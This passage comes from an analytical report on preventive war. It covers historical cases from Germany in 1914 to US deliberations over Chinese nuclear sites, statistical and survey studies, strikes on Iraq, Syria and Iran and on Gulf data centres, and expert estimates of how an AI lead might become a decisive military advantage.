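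Truman did not adopt the idea of preventive war, and he later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In August 1950, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him as head of the Air War College.

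One obstacle was that the United States had no quick way to win. The committee estimated that an attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, and warned that it might strengthen the population's will to fight. Under the war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, the Western allies expected to lose most of Western Europe and then have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, much as they had after 1942.

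The Soviet test gave American planners a more definite deadline. Truman ordered a review of strategy, and Acheson, by then secretary of state, gave the job to Paul Nitze. The chapter "NSC-68" in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior* recounts how his team worked on the paper of that name from February to April 1950. The team expected the Soviet Union to have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack. It still rejected preventive war, partly because most Americans would find it unacceptable and partly because an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. It recommended a rapid military build-up, which Truman accepted after the Korean War began in June.

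At that point the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them to Soviet targets. Soviet bombers could reach American cities only on one-way missions. But the United States had too few conventional forces to fight a general war with confidence, and rearmament took about two years to change this. In *A Wasting Asset* (1989), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that worry about the shifting balance shaped American policy throughout the period. The United States was cautious in late 1950 because it felt weak, and became more willing to escalate in Korea as its position improved.

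Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in January 1953, thought about preventive war more seriously than his public statements suggested, mainly because he feared the cost of an endless arms race. In 1954 a study group advising the Joint Chiefs proposed that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this went against American principles.

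Eisenhower decided against preventive war, and around the end of 1954 the official statement of national security policy ruled out both preventive war and acts meant to provoke a war. He doubted that victory would be worth having, since it would leave the United States responsible for a ruined territory stretching from central Europe to the Pacific. He also believed that Soviet leaders did not want a war, because it would endanger their hold on power. To limit the expense of competing with them, he relied more on nuclear weapons and less on conventional forces.

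Historians still disagree about how close the United States came to preventive war. Gentile argues that planners in the 1940s thought more about winning a war than deterring one, and that Truman's memoirs attribute later ideas of deterrence to them. However, Truman and Eisenhower both rejected proposals for preventive war, and there is no sign that either set a date for an attack. Moral objections are also hard to separate from military ones. In 1950, both were reasons not to attack. By 1953, the military case for attacking was stronger in some respects, but the Soviet Union could also do more damage in return, and the decision did not change.

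### The United States and China's nuclear programme, 1963–64

In 1963 the United States had many thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. China could not hope to catch up soon, but President Kennedy feared that even a small Chinese arsenal would weaken the American position in Asia. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified records to show that his administration spent much of the year looking for ways to stop China from building one.

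Nobody in Washington knew how long the window would last. American intelligence agencies kept changing their forecast of the first test:

| Date of forecast | Expected first test |
|---|---|
| December 1960 | Probably 1963 |
| April 1962 | Probably after 1963, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at the soonest, more likely late 1964 or 1965 |
| 26 August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |
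| 15 October 1964 | Within six to eight months |

China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964, the day after the last of these forecasts. Some other estimates had put the test too early. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, note that air force analysts had thought a test possible as early as late 1961.

The main error was about the bomb's fuel. China used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, but analysts assumed that it would use plutonium and believed that they had found a plutonium reactor at Baotou. According to one State Department study, the Lanzhou plant might be impossible to complete, but it had produced its first satisfactory material by mid-January 1964. American officials considered a raid on Baotou alone, which would have left the Lanzhou plant standing.

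Kennedy first hoped to act with the Soviet Union, which was quarrelling with China. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act himself or accept American action. Kennedy was willing to give up a planned NATO nuclear force that the Soviet Union disliked. Khrushchev was not interested, and said having nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

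The other options looked poor. The Joint Chiefs had advised in April that overt force was unrealistic without Soviet support, because China might retaliate and the conflict might spread. They also saw no guarantee that China would keep to a test ban it had been coerced into signing. In September General Chiang Ching-kuo, visiting from Taiwan, proposed commando raids. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry several hundred men so far inland without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it required a very large number of sorties.

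Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, then examined the White House's largely unquestioned assumption that a Chinese bomb would be intolerable. He concluded in October 1963 that a bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because China would remain far more vulnerable to the United States than the United States would be to China. In a second study, in April 1964, he estimated that an attack would delay a Chinese bomb by perhaps four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The United States might also miss some of the sites. The one substantial benefit he saw was that an attack would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's.

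Not everyone accepted this. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Burr and Richelson are less sure whether he was endorsing an attack or further study of one.

President Johnson's senior advisers met on 15 September 1964, when a Chinese nuclear test already looked close. They preferred to let it happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral" military action, and the president agreed the same day. They would consider attacking the nuclear facilities only if fighting with China broke out for some other reason. The record of the meeting in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China* shows that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, regarded the test as inevitable and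 knew of no political step he would take if told its date. Ten days after the meeting, Bundy asked the Soviet ambassador about joint action and was refused again.

Historians dispute how serious the planning was. Bundy later dismissed it as talk, but the contingency plans and the approaches to Moscow suggest it went further. Kennedy died before the second study was complete, so no one can know whether he would have accepted its advice. Burr and Richelson think Lyndon Johnson's main reason for restraint was his aversion to a war with China. He was also running for election as the candidate of peace, which gave him another reason.

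### Window length, present odds and the price of waiting

| Case | Time the state thought it had | Prospects if it attacked | Prospects if it waited | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Two to three years | Good enough to risk a war | Russia too strong to fight | War |
| Japan, 1941 | Months | Early gains, then doubtful | Loss of its empire and the means to fight | War |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No closing date | Could not disarm the United States | A bomb of its own | Waited |
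| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | About four years, as of 1950 | Great damage but no quick victory | Greater danger, but deterrence possible | Waited |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Months to two years | A delay of four or five years | A weak nuclear rival | Waited |

A short window seems to explain when a state acts once it already regards the future as intolerable. The forecast for the Japanese fleet predated the oil embargo, but the embargo turned a general fear of decline into a deadline. A short window does not by itself explain which states fought. In September 1964 the United States had less time left than Germany had in 1914, but it did not attack.

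The odds of winning at the time explain even less. Japan had some of the worst odds of the five and fought, while the United States had overwhelming superiority over China and did not. Odds also fail to explain timing within single cases. Germany did not fight in 1905, when its chances were better than in 1914, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1953, when it was better prepared than in 1950. Poor odds probably helped restrain the United States in the late 1940s, and the Soviet Union even more, but good odds were not enough to produce an attack.

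The states that fought are easier to distinguish from those that did not by how bad they expected the future to be without a war. German and Japanese leaders thought they would cease to be great powers. American leaders expected to live with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union or China, and Soviet leaders expected to catch up. This fits Fearon's argument that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept.

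A government's view of that future can change even when the military balance does not. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson faced much the same Chinese nuclear programme, but Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable, while Johnson, with two careful studies available to his staff, acted as though he could tolerate one. A government that believed in an AI-based decisive strategic advantage might likewise change its mind after further study, in either direction.

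Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war. The cases of Germany and Japan support this claim. The Soviet Union is a partial exception, because it responded to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons by building its own rather than attacking. It could do this because the monopoly did not stop it from catching up. A state facing a rival's lead in AI would not have the same option if the lead compounded or the leader used it to hold others back.

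Five cases are too few to show which of these differences caused the wars. Both wars began before nuclear weapons existed, and all three cases of restraint came afterwards, so the bomb may explain more than any calculation about windows. A difference could also match the wars by chance. There are ten ways to pick two cases out of five, so an irrelevant trait shared by exactly two of the states would match the two wars one time in ten. Someone who tried ten such traits would find one perfect match on average.

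The cases are also not fully independent. Nitze, who led the drafting of NSC-68, also asked the Joint Chiefs in 1963 how the United States might coerce China. Two years later, as secretary of the navy, he and other officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. The American decisions on the Soviet Union and China may partly reflect the habits of one government.

The five cases are also famous because somebody proposed a war and left a record of it. Many other states have fallen behind a rival without any leader proposing an attack, and historians have had less reason to write about them. A list of well-known crises therefore makes preventive war look more common than it is.

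## Statistical studies, survey experiments and the results of past strikes

Five famous cases cannot show how often a growing lead ends in an attack, so researchers have collected larger sets of cases, including many in which nobody attacked. Most of their data concern nuclear programmes, because a first bomb is a large shift in power that other states can see coming, and they can estimate roughly when it will happen.

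### Which nuclear programmes states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied strikes that governments launched or seriously considered to stop nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. A history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and widely differing foreign policy interests each made a strike, or serious consideration of one, more likely.

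The coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If it comes from a logistic model, the usual kind for such data, the odds were about 17 times as high for pairs of states with that history. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 times to more than 120, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same coefficient. A calculation error is therefore unlikely, but the rerun added no new cases.

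In an earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attacks. But Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several governments that held back because of the likely consequences. India decided not to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected "severe blowback". These governments had still considered an attack, so the mismatch may arise because the expected consequences have little effect on whether a government draws up a plan but a large effect on whether it goes ahead.

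Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities in states without nuclear weapons, but most took place during wars already under way. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Strikes in peacetime are much rarer, though close calls are more common. Indira Gandhi, for example, approved a strike on Kahuta in Pakistan but called it off at the last minute.

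The United States and China meet all three of Fuhrmann and Kreps's conditions today, as they did in 1964, when the United States let China test its bomb. The conditions cover how threatening a rival looks but leave out how much time remains to stop it.

### Expected shifts in power and war

A successful preventive attack stops the growth in power that provoked it, so researchers who look only at how power actually changed will miss some of the clearest examples. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, instead used a statistical model to forecast each state's power, and from that estimated its chance of winning a future war. They found that other states were more likely to start a war against a state whose chance was expected to rise.

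This supports the bargaining models for wars in general, but a statistical forecast is not the same as what leaders believed. American intelligence agencies changed their forecast of China's first nuclear test several times in four years, and no model of national power would have reproduced their mistakes. A forecast based on past trends would also miss the kind of sudden breakthrough that people worry about in AI.

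### Schub on the size of the lead

Bell and Johnson's result does not show whether the same expected shift is more dangerous between equals or between a strong state and a weak one. Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, argues that the risk is greatest when a dominant state faces a weak but rising one. Schub thinks war is not especially likely when a rising state draws level with the leading one and overtakes it, which is the case that had most worried many scholars.

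The argument starts from a bargaining model much like Fearon's and Powell's. The rising state has a chance a of winning a war now and a chance b of winning one next period. A war costs the declining state a one-off amount c, and s is the discount factor. The declining state attacks if

sb − a > c(1 − s)²

The left side is the size of the shift, with next period's chance discounted. The right side is the largest shift that can happen without war, and it does not depend on the starting balance of power. So in this basic model, a lead does not change how large a shift has to be to cause a war.

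The first of Schub's two changes lets the cost of war, c, depend on the opponent, since fighting a weak state costs less than fighting a strong one. When c is lower, a smaller shift is enough to cause a war.

The other change is to assume that governments dislike risk. Schub measures a war's uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the chance of victory. This is 0.25 when the odds are even and 0.09 when one side has a 90% chance of winning. A government that is almost sure to win therefore has less reason to avoid war. By itself, this assumption would also make a state that was almost sure to lose less wary of fighting, because its outcome is equally certain. But the high cost of fighting a strong opponent would make that state more wary.

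The condition for war from the earlier bargaining models supports the same conclusion. The table shows how far a state's chance of winning would have to fall in one period before it attacked, assuming a discount factor of 0.9. As before, d is the share of the benefits that a war would destroy.

| Declining state's chance of winning now | d | Fall needed for war |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 | More than 12.2 points |
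| 50% | 0.2 | More than 8.3 points |
| 90% | 0.2 | More than 3.9 points |
| 90% | 0.05 | More than 1.7 points |

A state with a 90% chance of winning already expects to get most of the benefits by fighting, so its rival can offer it little more for staying at peace. The last row adds Schub's point about cost. If a war against a weak opponent destroyed only a twentieth of the benefits, a fall of less than two points would be enough.

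Schub tested the argument on 113 cases in which one state faced a rival with a nuclear programme, and on a separate set of 16 large shifts in capability among major powers. Schub measured a lead by relative military spending and estimated its effect with a logistic regression designed for rare events, controlling for shared borders, type of government, how relevant the two states were to each other and how long the shift was expected to last.

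Two pairs of states illustrate the result. Egypt and Iraq were close to equal between 1976 and 2002, with Egypt at 0.44 on a scale where 0.5 is parity. The United States stood at 0.98 relative to Iraq between 1987 and 2000. Moving from the first balance to the second raises the estimated probability of preventive conflict from 16% to 37%. The effect of the lead is statistically significant at the 99% level.

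The 113 cases are less informative than their number suggests because they are not independent. Iraq's programme, for example, appears in at least two of the pairs. Schub also warns that expected shifts in power do not happen at random. A weak state that thinks a strong enemy would attack may never start a nuclear programme, in which case the data would understate the danger. Hostility from a strong state could also both push a weak one to seek a bomb and make an attack more likely, in which case the data would exaggerate the effect of the lead itself.

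Schub's finding, which mainly concerns the leader's window, suggests that a larger lead makes the leader more likely to attack, provided the leader expects a weak rival to become much more powerful. Levy generally expected the opposite, except when an opponent was about to cross a threshold such as acquiring its first nuclear weapon.

The same finding is reassuring about the rival's window. A rival already far behind in AI is both weaker and declining, the combination Schub expects to be least dangerous. Schub is also optimistic about the United States and China, because only a large shift in power would lead to war between states that are close to equal. However, AGI might cause such a shift, and military spending figures would not reveal it in advance.

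### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

Hardly any of this evidence concerns attacks on states that already had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's survey describes a few plans for such attacks and one attempt. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. The Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal. Libya looked for partners to attack Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1981 and found none. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, but they came nowhere near it.

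In June 2025, a Ukrainian drone attack damaged Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries had been at war for more than three years, and Ukraine was not trying to stop a future shift in power.

The absence of past preventive attacks on nuclear-armed great powers is only limited evidence that future attacks are unlikely. If states had 20 comparable opportunities to launch such an attack and took none, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% per opportunity (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The past opportunities were also not comparable to an AI race, because no nuclear-armed great power has ever expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI.

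*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) examines pairs of nuclear-armed states and treats the balance between them as unstable when one has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Disputes were far more likely when the balance was stable, probably because both sides felt safer fighting at a lower level. An AI lead that threatened the rival's secure second strike would make the balance unstable, so on this evidence both states might avoid small clashes. However, the data cover disputes, not preventive attacks, and a state that expected to lose its secure second strike for good would have more at stake than in an ordinary dispute.

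### Survey experiments on public support

Experiments let researchers vary one feature of a threat at a time, which they cannot do with historical cases. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks told 762 British and 1,273 American adults about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. They randomly described the country as either a democracy or a non-democracy, and asked whether respondents would support an attack on its nuclear sites.

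| Respondents | Support if not a democracy | Support if a democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 34.2% | 20.9% | 13.3 points |
| American | 53.3% | 41.9% | 11.4 points |

People who read about a democracy felt less threatened by it and had more moral objections to attacking it. Their views of an attack's harmful consequences and chance of success changed little. This fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that states mostly target the programmes of autocracies.

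Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey pointed out in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018) that respondents who learn that a country is a democracy also assume other things about it, such as where it is and how rich it is. The effect found in experiments of this kind may therefore not come from democracy alone.

Mark Bell and Kai Quek ran a similar experiment in China for *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2018) and found that the Chinese public was also less willing to use force against a democracy. If this carried over to AI, Americans would be more willing to support an attack on a Chinese AI programme than Chinese people would be to support an attack on an American one.

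Alida Haworth, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans in 2019 about a preventive strike on North Korea, which already had nuclear weapons. Most opposed it, but about a third were in favour, and their support depended surprisingly little on how many North Koreans would die. Support for real strikes can be lower than for hypothetical ones. In a CNN poll taken just after the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, 44% of Americans approved and 56% disapproved.

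Tomz and Weeks gave every respondent the same six-month deadline, so their results cannot show whether a shorter window makes people more willing to attack. Dustin Tingley came closer to testing the theory of windows in a laboratory experiment, *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). Participants divided money over repeated rounds while their bargaining strength shifted. Bargaining failed more often when another round was more likely, as the bargaining models predict.

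None of these experiments was about an AI programme. Most people can picture a nuclear bomb, but respondents in an AI experiment would first have to decide whether the danger was real. Their support for a strike might depend heavily on how the researchers described the danger. Public opinion also matters less if a government attacks in secret, as it might through sabotage.

### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

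Past strikes give some idea of how long an attack can delay a weapons program. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq would otherwise have built several bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

The raid clearly closed one route to a bomb, since Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which was slow and expensive, and still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War began. Supporters of the raid see this as a delay of ten years or more.

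Dan Reiter disagreed in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), arguing that the raid removed a limited threat and provoked a bigger one. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. Within months of the attack, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar then led a secret enrichment programme. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later defected, said the effort grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Other claims he made about Iraqi weapons proved unreliable, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

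Both sides could be partly right, because a government can try much harder and still take longer. Iraq's larger effort after 1981 was much harder to detect. The United States did not know about some of the sites when it bombed Iraq in 1991, and those sites survived the war. Without that war, the 1981 raid might now look like a serious mistake.

Syria is a simpler case. In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to hide them from inspectors, and there is no sign that it ever restarted the project. The raid may not be the only reason, since civil war broke out in 2011.

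Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility and that neither was close to having a bomb. Those conditions made it easier for a strike to cause a long delay. They also meant that Israel had to act years before the threat was imminent, when it was hardest to be sure that the threat was real.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran had a far more developed programme, with several sites and a stock of highly enriched uranium. Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. According to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, American agencies estimated before the attack that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. The strikes therefore added about six months, the same delay as in the hypothetical timeline at the start.

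Other estimates vary widely:

| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Preliminary report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | A delay of a few months |
| July 2025 | Pentagon spokesman | A delay of one to two years |
| May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | Still nine months to a year to build a bomb |
| November 2026 | Ephraim Asculai, Israeli nuclear expert | Perhaps no more than another two or three years' delay |

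Some of these figures measure different things. The intelligence agencies estimated how long Iran would take to build a bomb, counting from a decision to build one. Asculai, interviewed in Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan*, estimated how long the damage would delay Iran. By late 2026, more than a year after the first strikes, Iran had no known bomb, but it is unclear how much of that is due to the damage and how much to Iran's own choice.

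The United States and Israel began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first. In March, American intelligence agencies told the Senate that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment capacity since June 2025, according to Notibomba's *Inteligencia de EEUU asegura que programa nuclear iraní quedó destruido*. The Trump administration, however, called the programme an imminent threat. After two months of war, the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. American strikes had concentrated on conventional forces, and few major nuclear targets remained that an attacker could easily destroy.

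Iran's enriched uranium also remained after the strikes. Before June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) thinks about half was in tunnels at Isfahan, but has had no access to the bombed sites since the strikes. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the quarter before the agency's November board meeting. The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

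The attackers gained time but lost visibility into the programme. The closing date moved later, but so did the date at which they would recognise a new attempt. If both dates move by the same amount, the attackers have no more usable time than before. Israel's killing of nuclear scientists makes the estimates even less certain, because outsiders cannot easily tell how much practical knowledge Iran has lost.

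Force has not produced a settlement with Iran either. In November 2026, American agencies judged that more strikes would probably not change Iran's negotiating demands much, according to Gulf News' *Has Iran’s surviving missile arsenal changed Trump’s war calculations?* American officials estimated, with low confidence, that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles. Israeli military intelligence warned that another attack could start a war on several fronts.

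### Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf

During the second war, Iran attacked commercial data centres, which AI also depends on. In early March 2026, its drones directly hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third in Bahrain damaged it, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

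Banking apps, payment platforms and company services across the region went down. Bahrain lost a second group of data centres in April, which took Amazon's whole cloud region there offline. At the end of April, Amazon still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

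More than six months after the strikes, damaged sites in Bahrain and the Emirates were still mostly offline. On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) adds that most customers had already moved elsewhere by then, some using backups. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

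These attacks were retaliation, not an attempt to stop an AI programme. The facilities were ordinary cloud data centres, so nobody learned how long a leading AI developer would take to recover from a similar attack. An AI company could keep copies of its models and code in other countries, just as Amazon's customers kept backups, but its chips would be harder to replace. A gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs at least $50 billion, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. AI data centres are also usually larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets.

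The threat of further attacks may also have slowed AI projects that Iran had not hit. The Emirates had planned a complex needing five gigawatts of power, with OpenAI as its first tenant, but by September OpenAI had not signed a lease. Emirati officials have suggested protecting data centres by building them underground and placing drone defences nearby, but building underground would add to their already very high cost.

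## Expert assessments of how soon an AI lead could become decisive

A lead in AI models is not yet a military advantage. The rival's window for preventive action would close for good only after the leader had turned better models into weapons, deployed them and overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent. Some experts think this could happen soon after a breakthrough in AI research, others think it would take years, and still others doubt it would happen at all.

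### The American lead in late 2026

In late 2026, the best Chinese AI models scored about as well across dozens of tests as the best American models had six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, though the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

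The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets similar results. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. In April, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

When the gap is measured in points instead of months, its size varies a lot with the choice of test. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports one analyst's figure of 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis moved 60% of its index to questions or answers that it keeps private, so that developers could not train on them, and gave more weight to practical tasks. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that after these changes, the gap between the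 top model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and most leading Chinese models are of this type.

All these figures are based on released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead, because American companies often hold back their most capable models for longer than Chinese companies do. That would make the true lead eight or nine months.

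The figures also include what China gains from American progress. American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that Chinese labs recover half of that lead through distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The lead could therefore widen even if American progress does not speed up. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation might widen the gap to nine months. Because chip access and distillation affect the gap so much, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the capabilities China developed itself from those it derived from American technology.

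The 13-month estimate also roughly indicates what an attack on data centres could achieve. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each is worth about three months. Destroying half of the leader's computing power would then cut its lead from 13 months to about 10. A rival would have to destroy about 94% of it to erase the lead.

The faster AI advances, the more progress a lead of a given number of months represents. If research ran at three times its present speed, a seven-month lead would represent as much progress as 21 months do now.

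None of these tests measures military power, and governments may not judge the race by test scores. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many Americans believe China is catching up or winning whatever the scores show, because they also count its electricity, engineers and data. A Chinese government that looked at American chips and spending could just as easily conclude that it was more than seven months behind.

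### The case for a rapid decisive lead

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of only months could be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places this argument in what it calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, once AI systems can do most AI research, human researchers no longer limit the pace and even a small lead compounds. The leader then uses its better systems to design new weapons and run the factories that make them, until it can disarm any opponent with little damage to itself.

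Aschenbrenner thinks AI could go from roughly human ability to substantially superhuman in a few months. The military effects would take longer, but he expects older militaries to be hopelessly outclassed within years. He also expects the advantage to hold against nuclear deterrents, because better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

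In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly suggest that a state that alone had superintelligence could overpower others much as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs, and they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a way to prevent this. The comparison illustrates how large a gap they have in mind. But the Aztecs could not strike back at Spain, so it is a poor guide to how a state that could destroy its opponent's cities would fare.

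### From better models to deployed weapons

AI research is probably the easiest step to speed up. It is mostly software work, as ChinaTalk points out, so a model that can write code on its own can help build its successor. However, the American lead has not compounded. It averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and is about the same now. Distillation may have hidden the effect. If so, the lead would start to grow once American companies kept their best systems to themselves.

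Weapons research depends more on physical experiments. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress, before the United States had sent the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines on its first deployment. These submarines rely on being hard to find to survive.

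A tenfold increase is a demanding assumption. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of k and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/k)

Even if AI did its share of a project instantly, the project would go ten times faster only if that share had previously taken at least 90% of the time. If sea trials and other experiments take half the time and AI cannot speed them up, the project can go at most twice as fast. AI might replace some experiments with simulations, but someone would still have to check the simulations against data from the real ocean.

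Cyber capabilities need few physical experiments and no factories, so they could arrive almost as soon as a new model does, but they might not give the leader an advantage for long. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches the scores of the leading closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. For two slightly older Chinese models, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. If the gap stays near half a year, the leader has about that long before its rival can use similar tools to launch attacks and find weaknesses in its own systems.

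Manufacturing is slower than design. Fearon, who developed the bargaining model of war, contributed a chapter to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. He writes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to go through factories, production processes and many small decisions on which people and organisations have conflicting preferences. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would remove some of these delays, but only after they were built.

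The country that leads in AI may not lead in manufacturing. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and its industry uses almost two-thirds of that. This could help China a great deal in building missiles and drones, though Qian thinks it matters little for building better AI models because China lacks the chips to use the power.

Armed forces then have to learn to use the AI systems they receive. National security leaders interviewed by Pruet and colleagues often called this the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Commanders have to test new systems, write doctrine and train people, and they have reason to move slowly when a mistake could start a nuclear war.

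*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a post on Pimpale's blog, estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm a nuclear rival. This is one writer's judgement, and the post is more optimistic than most about whether such a strike could work. Even two years is more than three times the present American lead of seven months. If the rival stayed seven months behind, it would match the leader's original AI systems at least 17 months before the leader could disarm it. The lead could become decisive only if it grew a great deal during that time, or if the later steps took months instead of years.

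### Why nuclear retaliation is hard to eliminate

Fearon argues that after AGI, nuclear weapons would still have their main effect, which is to let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An AI-driven boom in the leader's economy would not change this. Fearon compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker.

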